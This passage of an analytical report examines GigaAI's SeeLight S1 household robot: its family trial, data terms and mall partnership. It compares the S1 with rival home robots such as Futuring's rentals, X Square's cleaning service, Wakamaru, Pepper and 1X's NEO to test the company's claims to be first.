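The company has also surveyed people on what they would pay, and respondents found 50,000 to 100,000 yuan acceptable, China Daily reported. Zhu called the same range reasonable in his June interview with 网易. It isn't public how many people responded or what they had been told the robot could do. Someone who had seen the promotional video, in which the robot cooks and cleans the toilet, might offer much more than someone who had read the list of seven subtasks.

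Even if the survey is accurate, GigaAI would make little or no profit selling robots at the top of the acceptable range, which is roughly the hardware cost it hopes to reach in 2027. In May 2026 the hardware alone cost twice that price. GigaAI expects costs to fall quickly over one to two years as it ships more robots. But it first has to find customers while the robots are still expensive, which may be one reason it is also interested in factories and shopping malls.

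By 8 June, more than 2,000 people had messaged GigaAI's WeChat account about the free trial, roughly 20 for each of the 100 places. But they were asking for a free robot, and many people who like a machine won't buy it. For example, a November article on home robots in the People's Daily overseas edition describes an exhibition visitor with back pain who felt better after trying a massage robot but decided to wait until the price came down.

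### What trial families would agree to

GigaAI had not released the full terms of the trial when China Daily reported on it. Zhu told the newspaper that the general principle for choosing families was "reflecting real-life households and covering diverse family structures", and the company promised guidance on using the robot and a way to send feedback.

Some of the applicants would be demanding users. One was a working mother who looked after two children and her elderly parents. A couple, both 75, wanted a robot to do the housework, remind them to take their medicine and chat with them. Another applicant had two dogs and two cats that constantly made a mess. A trial in homes like these would test the S1 much harder than the model apartment did.

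How hard the test is depends on which homes GigaAI picks. Its published selection principle covers families but not the layout of their homes, so the company could choose a varied group of people who all have wide doorways and large kitchens. That would be sensible for a first trial, especially with a robot that is too bulky for some rooms, but the results would not carry over to smaller homes.

The reports also don't give the length of the trial or identify who is responsible if the robot breaks something or hurts someone. Huang Quanzhou, of the innovation centre, told China Daily that the trial would help explore a business model covering maintenance and after-sales service. That suggests GigaAI and its partners had not yet settled how to maintain and service robots in people's homes.

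The data terms are a little clearer. Users have to consent to the recording, and Ye Yun told China Daily that the company would use the data "solely for product research and optimization".

That limit is looser than it sounds. 智东西 explains that GigaAI builds its own robots and also sells its underlying models to other robot makers and industrial customers. Work on those models is product research too, so a recording made in a family's kitchen could help train a robot in another company's factory. Nothing in the published terms rules this out.

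The recordings could be valuable to GigaAI, which plans to have gathered a million hours of training data by the end of 2026 from robots and from handheld or wearable devices. If 100 household robots each worked eight hours a day for six months, they would add nearly 150,000 hours, about 15 per cent of that total. Eight hours a day is a high estimate for a robot with only a few chores, so the real contribution would probably be smaller. But recordings from occupied homes are scarce, so a "free" trial can be seen as an exchange of data for the use of a robot.

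For comparison, Liu Shaoshan, the AIRS researcher, gave the People's Daily overseas edition three rules for privacy in home robots:

- The robot should do as much of its seeing and deciding as possible inside the home, so that less sensitive material goes to the cloud.
- It should collect only what the task requires.
- Separate hardware, encryption, access controls and security audits should protect whatever it does collect.

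GigaAI's published terms cover consent and purpose but none of these rules. The first rule may be the hardest for the S1 to meet, because Zhu told 网易 that running the model on the robot was still an unsolved problem. If part of the model has to run on outside computers, the robot may have to send them images from inside the home. The terms also don't address visitors, or a parent's right to have recordings of a child deleted.

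### The S2 and the furniture malls

GigaAI was already planning the S1's replacement when it announced the order. The SeeLight S2 was due in the third quarter of 2026, when the S1 would also begin operating at scale. According to 智东西, the company would also open bookings for a "founding edition" of the S2 for real homes. A household that wanted to be an early customer would therefore have had good reason to skip the S1, and any robot that reaches shops in 2027 may well be the S2.

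According to 智东西's article, the S1 drew a strong public response, and under GigaAI's plan the breakthrough in the consumer market is expected to come from the S2 and a later S3. This also makes the S1 look more like a robot for publicity, testing and data collection than the product GigaAI expects most families to buy.

The S2's planned smaller base, longer battery life and wider reach also suggest that the S1 is least suited to small homes. The S1 had performed in a large model apartment, where space was presumably less of a problem than in a compact kitchen. Zhu also promised Shen and Du better algorithms, which are important because a better body alone would not make the robot better at choosing what to do. None of these changes is embarrassing for a first model, but a family testing an S1 would run into limits on where it can go, how long it can work, what it can reach and how well it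 chooses what to do.

In August, Zhu and Sun Shaoyan, GigaAI's vice-president for products, visited the headquarters of the furniture-mall chain Red Star Macalline (红星美凯龙), and the two companies agreed to work together, according to 中华网's promotional article. They plan to hold trials in the malls and to explore opening shops where visitors can see the robots. The article gives no number of robots, starting date or payment, and its wording (达成合作共识, "reached a consensus on cooperation") describes an understanding more than a purchase.

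If Red Star Macalline pays for the robots, GigaAI will have a commercial customer, but the robots will be doing reception work in a shop. The malls could matter more later as a place to sell robots to families who are already buying furniture. They also avoid some of the privacy problems of a home, since nobody lives in the showrooms. According to the article, malls have "unique advantages" in data security and in the variety of data they provide.

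Other Chinese companies are taking a similar route. Wu Yuhan, co-founder of Zeno Robotics (芝诺机器人), told the People's Daily overseas edition that it would start with hotels, laundries and care facilities, where the tasks are better defined, before moving into homes. GigaAI had set itself apart by going straight to the home. The mall agreement doesn't abandon that plan, but in the August article the company calls the home SeeLight's "final destination" and the malls the nearest "transfer station" on the way there, which is odd if its robots had already been in real homes since the spring.

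### After the third quarter

GigaAI was due to start the family trial, begin operating the S1 at scale and launch the S2 by the end of September 2026. Searches of Chinese-language news up to early December found no report that the family trial had started, that the S2 had launched or that anyone had bought an S1.

The trial has most likely been delayed, although GigaAI has not announced a delay. The company publicised the mall agreement when it was still only a plan, so it would probably have publicised a robot living with a family, which is bigger news. But the August article, published with five weeks of the quarter left, doesn't mention the family trial, the order or the S2. The trial could still have started quietly, and reports in English or posts on the company's WeChat account might describe it.

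Even with a delay of some months, GigaAI could still be early by the industry's own estimate. In November the People's Daily overseas edition reported an industry view that the first robots to reach ordinary homes over the next three to five years will most likely be those that patrol the home, fetch things, do simple tidying or help elderly people with non-medical tasks. GigaAI has described the S1 doing tasks close to fetching and tidying. A shop launch in June 2027, the date Fast Company gave, would fall near the start of that period.

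## Household robots sold, rented or hired out in China

While GigaAI was still preparing its free trial, at least two other Chinese companies were charging households for work done by two-armed robots. Shanghai-based Futuring Robot (未来不远) rents out its robots by the month, and Shenzhen-based X Square Robot (自变量机器人) sends its robots into homes alongside human cleaners. Other companies sell or take orders for humanoids that talk, teach or entertain, and one of them has announced far more orders than any maker of chore robots.

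### Futuring Robot's monthly rentals

Futuring Robot began charging for trials in people's homes in the second half of 2025, according to Gasgoo's *Futuring Robot closes CNY 200 million angel round*. By the time of that report, its robots had worked for over 21,000 hours in more than 200 homes. The report is undated, but it says the company had yet to launch its second-generation robot. That robot, the F2, launched on 9 April 2026, according to Gasgoo's *Futuring Robot Launches Next-Generation Home Robot F2, Starting from 36,000 Yuan*. Futuring had therefore reached 200 homes at least five weeks before GigaAI presented the S1.

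The company's exhibitor profile, World Robot Conference's *Shanghai Futuring Robotics Technology Co., Ltd*, lists more than 500 paying households and 50,000 hours in total by June 2026. Co-founder Louis Shen (沈路易) repeated the household figure in July to 胡 (2026), whose *WAIC观察｜机器人进家* reports from an AI conference in Shanghai. Both figures come from the company. 胡 saw one of the robots on the stand holding an advertisement for the rental, which confirms that the company offers rentals but not how many customers it has.

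Futuring first offered one-day trials, then weekly rentals at about 700 yuan, and now charges 3,000 yuan (about USD 446) a month, according to *Chinese company making robots cheaper, renting them out* (2026), a report from Beijing by the Pakistani news agency APP. In August, households could still rent a robot for only a month at a time, and bookings already ran into December.

The 500 households are therefore a running total, and the number of robots must be much smaller. Five hundred one-month rentals spread evenly over a year would need only about 42 robots, and the early one-day and one-week rentals would need fewer still. If every household had paid for one month, the rent would come to 1.5 million yuan (about USD 223,000), which is small but still commercial revenue.

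The 50,000 hours are harder to interpret, because they average 100 for each of the 500 households and a one-day trial can contribute 24 at most. Either the later customers used their robots for several hours a day, or the company counts time when a robot is switched on but idle. The claim in Futuring's profile of "sustained, long-term paid usage" doesn't fit well with a one-month limit.

Shen suggested to APP that some low-priced household schemes exist mainly to collect data from real homes and train world models, rather than to earn rent. The short contracts suit the company too, because a robot that moves every month collects data from more homes. Households in GigaAI's free trial similarly provide data in exchange for using the robot, but Futuring's customers pay as well.

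Whether the robot is a humanoid is less clear. The company's profile describes its products as general-purpose household robots and doesn't use the word "humanoid". *Futuring F1*, a page in There's AI For That's robot directory, lists the first model as a humanoid released on 9 November 2025, but a directory label is weak evidence. The specifications listed there are more useful. The F1 can cross obstacles only 20 millimetres high, which suggests wheels. The F2 has two arms modelled on human ones, and 胡 describes a robot with a "smile". Futuring's robots probably count as household humanoids in the broad sense that also includes the S1.

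Like the S1, these robots are hard to call "general-purpose". Gasgoo repeats a long list of uses for the F2, including tidying toys and clothes, running the washing machine and dishwasher, fetching deliveries, preparing simple meals and feeding pets. But 胡 found that the robots on the stand could do little housework. They opened bottles of cola slowly and played chess with visitors. Shen told her that the current focus was keeping children company and watching over old people who live alone, with some tidying of toys and clothes.

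APP reports that Futuring's rental robot costs more than 20,000 yuan to build, about a tenth of what Zhu's statements imply for the S1 in May 2026. Seven months' rent would cover the cost of building Futuring's robot. The two companies may count costs differently, but a tenfold gap probably means that Futuring's robot is much simpler.

### X Square's cleaning visits

In March 2026, X Square Robot (2026) announced the Shenzhen cleaning service that the city government also promoted as a national first. Customers could book it through 58.com, a household-services platform that offers home visits under the brand 58 Daojia (58到家).

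The human cleaner who accompanies the robot does the harder work. On a visit that the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission publicised, the robot straightened shoes, cleared toys, returned books to a bookcase, wiped surfaces, cleaned the cat litter box and carried the rubbish to the door. The cleaner did the deep disinfection and mite removal, talked with the customer, and folded a duvet with the robot. AFP's *AI robot cleaners leave the lab for China's living rooms* (2026) describes a visit to a Beijing flat where the cleaner scrubbed the floor on her knees while the robot folded clothes from the sofa.

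Customers were paying little for the robot itself. In March a resident told Shenzhen Daily, whose article the commission republished, that three hours cost 74 yuan, about half the price of an ordinary clean. By June the price was 149 yuan. 梁 (2026) explains in *149元保洁，机器人先被普通家庭上了一课* that this pays for a complete visit by a human cleaner, with the robot taking on some of the tasks. Customers can refuse to have the robot switched on and still get their cleaning. The first customers therefore got a discount on a visit that included a robot and later ones paid the normal rate, so neither price is evidence that a household would pay extra for the robot's work.

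An X Square engineer usually comes too. 梁 describes cleaner, robot and engineer arriving together as the normal arrangement, and an engineer helped the robot into the Beijing flat that AFP visited. The company had hoped to avoid this. Its chief executive, Wang Qian, said in April that visits hardly needed company staff on site any more. He told 赵 (2026), in *对话自变量CEO王潜*, that remote staff would take control when a robot got stuck, much as they do for driverless taxis.

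It is unclear when the service fully opened. X Square said in March that users could book "now", and 58.com called the service a pilot. A month later, Wang said the company would provide the paid service in May, when anyone would be able to order it. Most likely, a small paid pilot began in Shenzhen in March, and a wider launch with a newer robot model followed in late May. On 21 April, X Square had promised that the new generation would enter homes in 35 days, which would be 26 May, six days after the S1's launch.

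The pilot puts X Square ahead of GigaAI if it took paying customers. Science and Technology Daily's *Robots Move into Home* (2026) described the service as running on 18 May, two days before the S1's launch. However, its example was Chen Guo, a Shenzhen resident whom Shenzhen Daily had already featured in March, so the two articles describe the same case. AFP provides better evidence. Its photographer was in a customer's home in Beijing on 21 May, and it reported that around 200 households had booked since March, though it didn't give a source for that figure. At 149 yuan each, 200 visits would bring in less than 30,000 yuan.

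Sources describe X Square's robot differently. AFP describes the model it saw, the Quanta X1 Pro, as a tall wheeled robot with two mechanical claws. A caption in Shenzhen Daily's *Shenzhen's home-cleaning robot service grabs overseas attention* (2026) calls an X Square robot laying a table "humanoid". 梁 lists the company's wheeled two-armed robots and its humanoids as separate products. If "humanoid" can include wheeled robots, as it does in GigaAI's usage, the cleaning robot is about as humanoid as the S1.

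Critics in China have asked whether the service is for consumers or is an experiment in collecting data. In *机器人进家庭* (温, 2026), Gan Ruyi, X Square's head of algorithms, says that it meets real users' needs, but that the company also uses it to find out what its robots can't yet do. AFP calls such services largely a data-gathering exercise. Both descriptions can be right, and households paid for the visit in either case.

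58.com seems to want more of these robots. In August it signed a framework agreement with a second maker, OneRobotics, that covers robot deployment and the sharing of real-world data, according to Gasgoo's *OneRobotics, 58.com Reach Deep Cooperation* (2026). The report mentions no deliveries, so unlike X Square, OneRobotics has only a plan for paid work in homes so far.

### Renting, buying or paying a cleaner

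GigaAI isn't selling the S1 and Futuring doesn't rent for longer than a month, so a household can't choose between buying an S1 and renting long term. If it could, rent at 3,000 yuan a month would reach 100,000 yuan, roughly GigaAI's cost target for the S1, after about 33 months. On these figures alone, a family that wanted a robot for three years would spend slightly less by buying an S1 at that price.

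The calculation leaves out repairs. A renter can return a broken robot, but an owner has to pay for repairs once any warranty ends. If maintenance cost an owner 10 per cent of the purchase price each year, which is only a guess, renting would stay cheaper for about 46 months.

It also leaves out how quickly these robots become outdated. Futuring went from its first paid trials to a second model in under a year, and GigaAI announced plans for the S2 within weeks of launching the S1. Someone who bought an S1 could still be four years from breaking even when GigaAI had already turned to a newer model. Resale would recover some of the money, but nobody yet knows how much.

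Working speed is probably the biggest omission. At the 58.com price, a month's rent of 3,000 yuan would pay for about 20 three-hour visits from a cleaner, or 60 hours of cleaning. 100,000 yuan would cover around 670 visits, or one a week for nearly 13 years. A robot is there all day, so it can take an hour over the laundry without bothering anyone. But to justify the rent as a cleaning expense, it would have to do roughly 60 hours of a cleaner's work each month, and Futuring's robot doesn't do most of what a cleaner does.

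Futuring's customers must therefore be paying for something else as well, such as company for a child or the novelty of having a robot at home. They may eventually be able to buy the F2, which is cheaper than the S1. Its starting price of 36,000 yuan equals a year's rent, but Gasgoo reported only that the company was taking reservations for home trials, not that it had delivered any robots to buyers.

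### Robots that have only been shown

Astribot's S1 is the clearest earlier example of a Chinese robot that looked like a household helper. The company first showed it in April 2024 and launched it a few months later, nearly two years before GigaAI's event in Wuhan. Astribot's robot has a wheeled base, a bending support in place of legs, and two arms with two-fingered grippers. In the launch video, it makes waffles, serves tea, vacuums a room and feeds a cat.

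New Atlas reports Astribot's assurance that the video runs at normal speed and that nobody controlled the robot remotely, except when it was teasing the cat. Press reports of GigaAI's video offer less assurance. New Atlas also noticed a cable attached to the base, so the robot may not have been running on its battery. The article gives no price, order date or delivery. Astribot has a better claim than GigaAI to be "first" if showing a wheeled humanoid doing varied chores is enough, but the launch doesn't show that a household could get one.

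Two other makers are more cautious about such demonstrations. At the conference in July 2026, 胡 watched Fourier's two-legged GR-3 fetch an apple at a visitor's request. She also saw Spirit AI's (千寻智能) Moz1 put a cola in a fridge and a bowl in a dishwasher when told only to "tidy the living room". These actions are close to what the S1 did in its model apartment. Staff from both companies told her the housework was a demonstration and that they weren't yet considering the home market.

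### Humanoids for company and education

The largest announced orders are for robots that don't do chores. UBTech, a Shenzhen company that also makes factory humanoids, launched the U1 on 30 June 2026. It has silicone skin and comes in a 168-centimetre female version and a 183-centimetre male version. *UBTech launches lifelike humanoid robots built for companionship in China* (Chang, 2026) reported prices from 119,800 to 990,000 yuan. Staff at the launch said the robot could hold a conversation and keep eye contact, and that they would sell it only to adults.

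UBTECH (2026) announced 13,361 cumulative orders by launch day. At list prices, these would be worth about 1.6 billion yuan even if all were for the cheapest model. But the company doesn't say how many customers had paid in full, how large any deposits were or whether dealers had placed some of the orders. The announcement mentions deliveries of the industrial Walker S but not of the U1. The cheapest version, the U1 Lite, whose price appeared in headlines, is a partial torso rather than a full humanoid.

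UBTech includes "premium domestic service applications" in a long list of possible uses but names no chores. The features it describes are a moving face, lip movements that match its speech and a memory of past conversations. 苏 reported that visitors to an exhibition in Wuzhen in November were posing for photographs with a U1 that could make dozens of small facial expressions.

Bumi (小布米), from Noetix (松延动力), is much smaller, at under a metre tall. 胡 reports that it was selling well on Chinese shopping sites by July 2026 but gives no sales figure. Noetix promotes it for education and companionship, and children can learn to program it. Bumi is too short to reach a kitchen worktop, so it would be poorly suited to housework.

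The Qiyuan Q1 is smaller still, at 88 centimetres tall and about 15 kilograms, and folds up to fit in a backpack. The T1 is about a metre tall and converts between a wheeled humanoid for use in the house and a four-legged walker for outdoors. Both come from a subsidiary of Swancor Advanced Materials (上纬新材), which opened public pre-orders on 23 August 2026 with a 1,000-yuan deposit. *启元机器人开卖，人形机器人迎来进家庭时刻* (向, 2026), a very favourable account of the launch, lists companionship, play, photography and programming among their uses.

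First deliveries were due in September, but in the middle of that month China Daily's *Robotics companies eye homes as potential market* (2026) still described them as coming soon. Swancor had reported 210 million yuan (about USD 31 million) in advance payments for its consumer robots, but it received that money in the first half of the year, before public pre-orders opened. It would also take 210,000 deposits of 1,000 yuan to reach that sum. Most of the money probably came from distributors or other businesses, so it would indicate what shops expect to sell, and only indirectly what families want.

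These companies have practical reasons to avoid housework. A companion robot has to understand speech, answer sensibly and move its face or arms, and misunderstanding a question doesn't damage anything in the home. 向 argues that a robot that must first match a human housekeeper may never become a mass-market product, and describes the Q1's small size and yielding joints as ways to make it safe around children. Swancor's researchers have still worked on chores. The company says one of its models lets a robot find clothes around a real home, carry them and load them into a washing machine without help, but it hasn't made this a selling point of either product.

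*从情绪陪伴到聪明能干，机器人进家庭要几步* (李, 2026) covers a September forum where robot company executives made a similar case. Zhu Xing, who runs Ant Group's robotics company (蚂蚁灵波), said emotional companionship, help with simple tasks and full replacement of domestic workers each need different models and hardware. He would start with companionship and simple help, and let robots learn more over several years in the home. Wang Cong, chief executive of D-Robotics (地瓜机器人), said current systems mostly generalise within one task, so a new task usually means training another model. Both men sell robot technology and would gain if customers accepted modest products now, but their explanation fits what the companies offer.

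### Which robots had paying users before 20 May 2026

The table sets out what each company offers and how much of the record depends on its own figures.

| Robot | Form | Housework | First offered | Price | Number announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Futuring F1 and F2 | Two arms, probably on wheels | Tidying toys and clothes; maker lists many more chores | Paid trials from second half of 2025 | 3,000 yuan a month; F2 from 36,000 yuan | Over 500 paying homes by June 2026 (company) |
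| X Square's cleaning robot | Two arms on wheels | Tidying, wiping, litter, folding | March 2026 | 74, later 149 yuan for three hours, with a cleaner | About 200 households by June 2026 (AFP) |
| Astribot's S1 | Two arms on wheels | Cooking, tea and vacuuming on video | Shown in 2024; no offer reported | Not given | None |
| UBTech U1 | Lifelike full body or partial torso | No specific chores | Launched 30 June 2026 | 119,800 to 990,000 yuan | 13,361 orders (company) |
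| Noetix Bumi | Humanoid under 1 metre | None | On sale by July 2026 | Not given | None |
| Qiyuan Q1 and T1 | 88-centimetre humanoid; shape-changing robot of about 1 metre | None | Public pre-orders from 23 August 2026 | 1,000-yuan deposit; full price not given | 210 million yuan in advance payments (company) |

Futuring Robot has the strongest claim to have come before GigaAI. It was renting two-armed robots to households months before the S1's launch, and rental counts as commercial supply. The main weakness is that the customer numbers come from the company. But even if they are inflated, a handful of paying homes in early 2026 would be enough to put Futuring Robot ahead of GigaAI.

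X Square also qualifies, because its robot was part of a paid service. Its case has better support from outside witnesses, but it is commercially weaker because the customer was hiring a cleaner and the robot came at no extra charge. Anyone who thinks "commercial" should mean that people pay for the robot's own work could reasonably exclude X Square. Either way, its more ambitious publicity is wrong, because Futuring's paid trials had started the year before the 58.com partnership, which 赵's article presented as the first time anywhere that robots had entered homes to help with the complexities of domestic life.

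A stricter definition of "humanoid" would exclude both companies' wheeled robots and the S1. Companies in China were already making money from legged humanoids by then, but not from housework. In December 2025 a rental platform in Shanghai was offering a basic humanoid that waved, walked and shook hands for around 3,000 yuan a day, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai launches nation's first open robot leasing platform* (2025). Futuring charges the same amount for a month.

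Of the companion robots, the Q1 and T1 came too late to precede the S1, as did UBTech's U1, which launched six weeks after GigaAI's event. Bumi may have reached its first buyers earlier, but it is a predecessor only if any small humanoid in a home counts, regardless of whether it can pick things up.

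## Household humanoids sold or ordered outside China

GigaAI's Chinese-language launch wording limits the claim to China, but the English phrase "first commercial robot butler" does not, so robots from any country can count against it. The earliest such robot went on sale in Tokyo in 2005.

### Wakamaru and Pepper

Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, a Japanese engineering company, took orders for a home humanoid called Wakamaru between 16 September and 31 October 2005. It planned to sell 100 robots for 1.58 million yen each to residents of Tokyo's 23 central wards, and to choose buyers by lottery if too many people applied, according to The Japan Times' *MHI to sell android for home use* (2005). Wakamaru was a metre tall, weighed 30 kilograms and moved on wheels. It could remember its owner's appointments and warn of a break-in.

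techpartner.news' *Mitsubishi banking on robot companion's charm* gives the price as USD 14,260, plus about 10,000 yen a month for maintenance. In the morning the robot woke its owner with the headlines and the weather forecast. An owner who was out could phone it and look around the house through a camera on its forehead.

Engadget's *Mitsubishi's Wakamaru bot isn't ready to integrate into society* (2007) reported that Mitsubishi received only a few dozen orders for Wakamaru and shipped fewer robots than that. Some customers lived in homes with several floors or had no internet connection, so the robot would have been of little use to them. People also expected it to sweep and cook, which it couldn't do. Mitsubishi turned to renting Wakamaru to companies while it worked on arms that could carry a drink or a newspaper.

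Wakamaru still fits the plain meaning of "commercial household humanoid". It had a human-like upper body and two arms, and Mitsubishi sold it to families more than twenty years before GigaAI's launch. Engadget doesn't give the number delivered, but even a few would be enough for it to count as commercial. Mitsubishi also made its own carefully worded claim to a first, telling reporters that no robot with "this level of communications" had been sold for home use before.

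Pepper, a wheeled humanoid from the Japanese technology group SoftBank, reached far more people. SoftBank presented it in 2014 and began selling it to Japanese consumers in June 2015. It cost 198,000 yen, but service and insurance fees brought the three-year total to more than a million yen. The first 1,000 sold out within a minute. SoftBank stopped production in 2020 after making about 27,000, according to 华尔街见闻's *孙正义携60亿美元杀回人形机器人赛道* (2026). Many went to shopping centres, banks, hotels and SoftBank's own shops, so the number in homes must be much smaller.

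Pepper could recognise facial expressions, had a tablet on its chest, and used its arms mainly for gestures. Like Wakamaru, it provided companionship and information, which made it more like UBTech's U1 than a robot that does housework. "Butler" implies housework, so neither robot disproves the phrase if that word is taken literally, but both disprove any claim that nobody had sold a humanoid for the home.

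### What a NEO deposit buys

NEO is the best-known attempt to sell a humanoid that does chores. Its maker, 1X, was founded in Norway and is now based in California. NEO has two legs, stands about 168 centimetres tall and weighs 30 kilograms, so it meets even a strict definition of "humanoid". 华尔街见闻 reports that 1X put an earlier robot, EVE, which has two arms and moves on wheels, into factories and some commercial buildings from 2022, but not into homes.

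Orders for NEO opened on 28 October 2025, almost seven months before GigaAI presented the S1. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), the launch announcement, offered "Early Access" for USD 20,000 with priority delivery in 2026, or a subscription at USD 499 a month with later delivery. Merritt reports a six-month minimum for the subscription, so subscribers would pay at least about USD 3,000.

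Customers pay much less than that to join the queue. The order page, 1X's *NEO*, asks for a refundable deposit of USD 200. Under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), the deposit buys a place on a waiting list and not a robot. The later steps are:

- 1X emails the customer an invitation to buy or subscribe, but makes no promise about when.
- The customer can get the deposit back until 14 days after the invitation, and loses it after that even if they decide not to buy.
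- A buyer then pays the rest of the price in full. 1X accepts the order only when it takes the money, and can change the price at any time before then.

The company can also cancel a pre-order for any reason if it returns the deposit. The terms describe published specifications and performance data as a general illustration, not a warranty. These terms are not unusual for a product still in development, but the announcement's "priority delivery in 2026" is a firmer promise than anything in them.

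Customers booked 10,000 robots in the first five days, which 1X described as its whole production capacity for the next year. If everyone paid the standard deposit, the company collected about USD 2 million, compared with the USD 200 million it would receive from selling them all at full price. The bookings are good evidence that many people are interested in a household humanoid, but much weaker evidence that they will pay USD 20,000 for one.

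These 10,000 bookings don't include the robots covered by 1X's agreement with the investment firm EQT. Under that agreement, 1X would place up to 10,000 NEOs over five years in sectors such as manufacturing and healthcare, according to humanoid.guide's *1X Secures Deal to Deploy 10,000 Neo Humanoid Robots*. Those robots would go to businesses, whereas the consumer terms allow only personal use at home.

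### The chores and the remote operator

1X promises in its launch announcement that NEO will fold laundry, organise shelves and tidy rooms. Owners can give it a list of chores and a time to do them. 1X promises simpler abilities from the first day: opening the door for guests, fetching things and turning off the lights at night.

On its order page, 1X gives "Get the door" as an example of what NEO does by itself and "Laundry" as an example of a job for a remote operator. Early owners should therefore expect a person to help with laundry, the chore that 1X advertises most prominently. On its product page, 1X states that NEO "works autonomously by default" but promises early buyers only "foundational autonomy".

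In what 1X calls Expert Mode, the owner of a NEO robot chooses a task and a time in the app, and an employee connects at that time. 1X says an expert will "guide" the robot or "remotely supervise" it. Gizmochina reports more directly that the operator can take control of NEO with a virtual-reality headset. 1X then uses the recorded session to train NEO, so that it may later do the job without help.

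Each session needs the owner's consent. Owners can also mark rooms that the robot must not enter and have it blur people's faces, according to The Robot Report. A light on the robot's head shows when a session is under way. Buyers of the first robots must also accept in general that 1X staff will see them and their homes through NEO's cameras, according to *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры* (2026), an article in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра. If an owner refused every session, the robot could only answer the door and fetch things.

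The pre-order terms don't mention remote operators. They leave the detailed conditions to a sales contract that customers see when they are invited to buy, so people who have paid a deposit may not have seen the final rules on who is allowed to see inside their home.

NEO is still a commercial product when someone operates it remotely, because the household is paying for a service either way. Remote operation does weaken the claim that the robot is general-purpose, particularly as operators did nearly all the housework in early press tests. It also affects whether the business is viable. If an operator costs an illustrative USD 20 an hour, 25 hours of help would use up a month's subscription before 1X had paid anything towards the robot. 华尔街见闻 similarly argues that NEO's success depends on how quickly the need for human help falls.

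### How many NEOs have reached paying homes

No delivery to a paying household had been confirmed by early December 2026. 1X has clearly built robots, but its own staff had priority for them.

1X's *NEO Factory*, published on 30 April 2026, acknowledges that the question the company hears most is "Where is my NEO?" Some customers would get their robot in 2026 and others later. Robots then leaving the new factory in Hayward, California, were going first to 1X's own team for development and testing in homes. The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* confirms that internal testing came before customer deliveries.

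1X did not say how many robots it had built, but it reported that the factory had made 17,000 motors. The order page lists 75 separate joint movements. If each movement uses one motor, 17,000 motors would be enough for about 225 robots. The estimate is rough because some motors will have gone to testing or spares, but it suggests that 1X had built low hundreds of robots at most when it had already taken orders for 10,000.

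The factory is meant to reach 10,000 robots a year, and 1X hopes a second site will help raise the rate to 100,000 a year by the end of 2027. In May, heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* gave the end of the year as the target for the first private deliveries.

On 27 August, 凤凰网's *孙正义，盯上了人形机器人公司1X* (2026) stated that NEO had not yet reached consumers. The headline of the Компьютерра article, published two months later, says that humanoids have finally arrived in people's apartments. The text describes the deposit, the prices and the plan to deliver in 2026, but does not mention any customer who has received a robot.

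1X could have made a first delivery in November or early December and still met its schedule. But it had promised customers more frequent updates, so it would have had good reason to publicise a delivery.

The Information's *SoftBank in Talks to Buy Majority Stake in Humanoid Maker 1X* reported in August that the deal would value 1X at about USD 6 billion. It would give SoftBank a second household humanoid, six years after the company stopped making Pepper. But 1X had tried to raise money at a USD 10 billion valuation the year before and got less than half the sum it wanted, according to 凤凰网. A high valuation reflects what investors hope NEO will become and is little evidence of whether it is in use.

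### Other companies' home robots

Five other robots often appear in the same comparisons. Their makers announced the plans described here between October 2025 and February 2026, and may have changed them since.

Weave Robotics, a Californian start-up, made the offer closest to an ordinary purchase. Its Isaac 0 has two arms on a stationary base and folds laundry. Weave offered it to homes in the San Francisco Bay Area for USD 7,999, or USD 450 a month, with shipping from February 2026. An employee can help remotely when the robot gets stuck on a garment. If Weave kept to that schedule, some families were paying for a two-armed chore robot about three months before the S1's launch. However, because Isaac 0 can't move around and does only one chore, it is a predecessor only under a very loose version of GigaAI's claim.

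Sunday Robotics, also in California, invited families to apply for a test programme instead of taking orders. Its robot, Memo, has two arms on a wheeled base. The company demonstrated it clearing a table, loading a dishwasher and folding socks, and planned to place it with 50 households from late 2026. The programme resembles GigaAI's family trial in size and purpose.

Figure makes two-legged robots for factories and designed its Figure 03 for homes too. It has shown its robots doing laundry and dishes. When the company presented Figure 03 in October 2025, it gave no consumer price and didn't open orders.

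The other two robots appeared at CES, the Las Vegas technology show, in January 2026. CLOiD, made by the South Korean company LG, has a torso with two five-fingered hands on a wheeled base. LG demonstrated it fetching milk, putting a croissant in an oven and folding laundry, but announced no price or sale date. SwitchBot's Onero H1 also has two arms and wheels. SwitchBot showed it doing breakfast and laundry tasks and said pre-orders would open soon. The brand sells mostly outside China but belongs to OneRobotics, the Shenzhen company that later signed the agreement with 58.com, so the Onero H1 is arguably another Chinese rival.

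Sharma, who covered the S1's launch for the gadget site Homecrux, thought every humanoid at the show looked far from ready for a real home. He was more hopeful about the S1, which he described as built specifically for household chores. But he also compared its appearance to LG's robot and its functions to SwitchBot's, which those companies had shown four months earlier.

### Orders, deliveries and paid use

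Companies tend to date a "first" from the earliest milestone that suits them. A robot can have thousands of orders but no users, as NEO did for most of 2026, or be in homes without anyone having paid for it. The table lists the dates of these milestones separately for the robots with the best claims to be first, and also includes Futuring's rental robot from China.

| Robot | First orders from households | First delivery to a customer | Paid use in a home |
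|---|---|---|---|
| Wakamaru | September 2005 | By July 2007; fewer than a few dozen | Yes, but not for chores |
| Pepper | June 2015 | 2015 | Yes, but not for chores |
| Futuring F1 | Second half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | Yes, by the company's account; light tidying |
| NEO | 28 October 2025 | None confirmed; planned for 2026 | None confirmed |
| Isaac 0 | Early 2026 | Planned from February 2026 | Not confirmed; laundry folding only |
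| SeeLight S1 | None known; a hundred-unit order announced in June 2026, buyer unnamed | None confirmed | None confirmed; possible shop sale in June 2027 |

GigaAI is behind 1X on all three dates. 1X was taking deposits from households before GigaAI had publicly named the S1. The two companies are closer on deliveries than the publicity around 1X's NEO suggests, because neither has a confirmed customer with a robot at home. NEO is further along in other ways, since 1X has published its prices and order terms and has a dedicated factory for it.

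GigaAI's boldest claim is that the S1 was the world's first general-purpose humanoid to enter real homes, but some NEOs were already in homes three weeks before the Wuhan launch. 1X wrote on 30 April that it was expanding a programme in which employees tested NEO at home. GigaAI could object that NEO isn't general-purpose if an operator does the hard chores, but the S1 isn't clearly general-purpose either. It has been shown publicly doing only a few chores, in an apartment where it had trained.

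1X's claim that NEO is the first "consumer-ready" humanoid has similar problems to GigaAI's. Pepper was on sale to consumers ten years earlier. 1X's claim is true only if "ready" means able to do housework, and NEO's early buyers will partly depend on an operator for that.

### A planned chore robot at about USD 15,000

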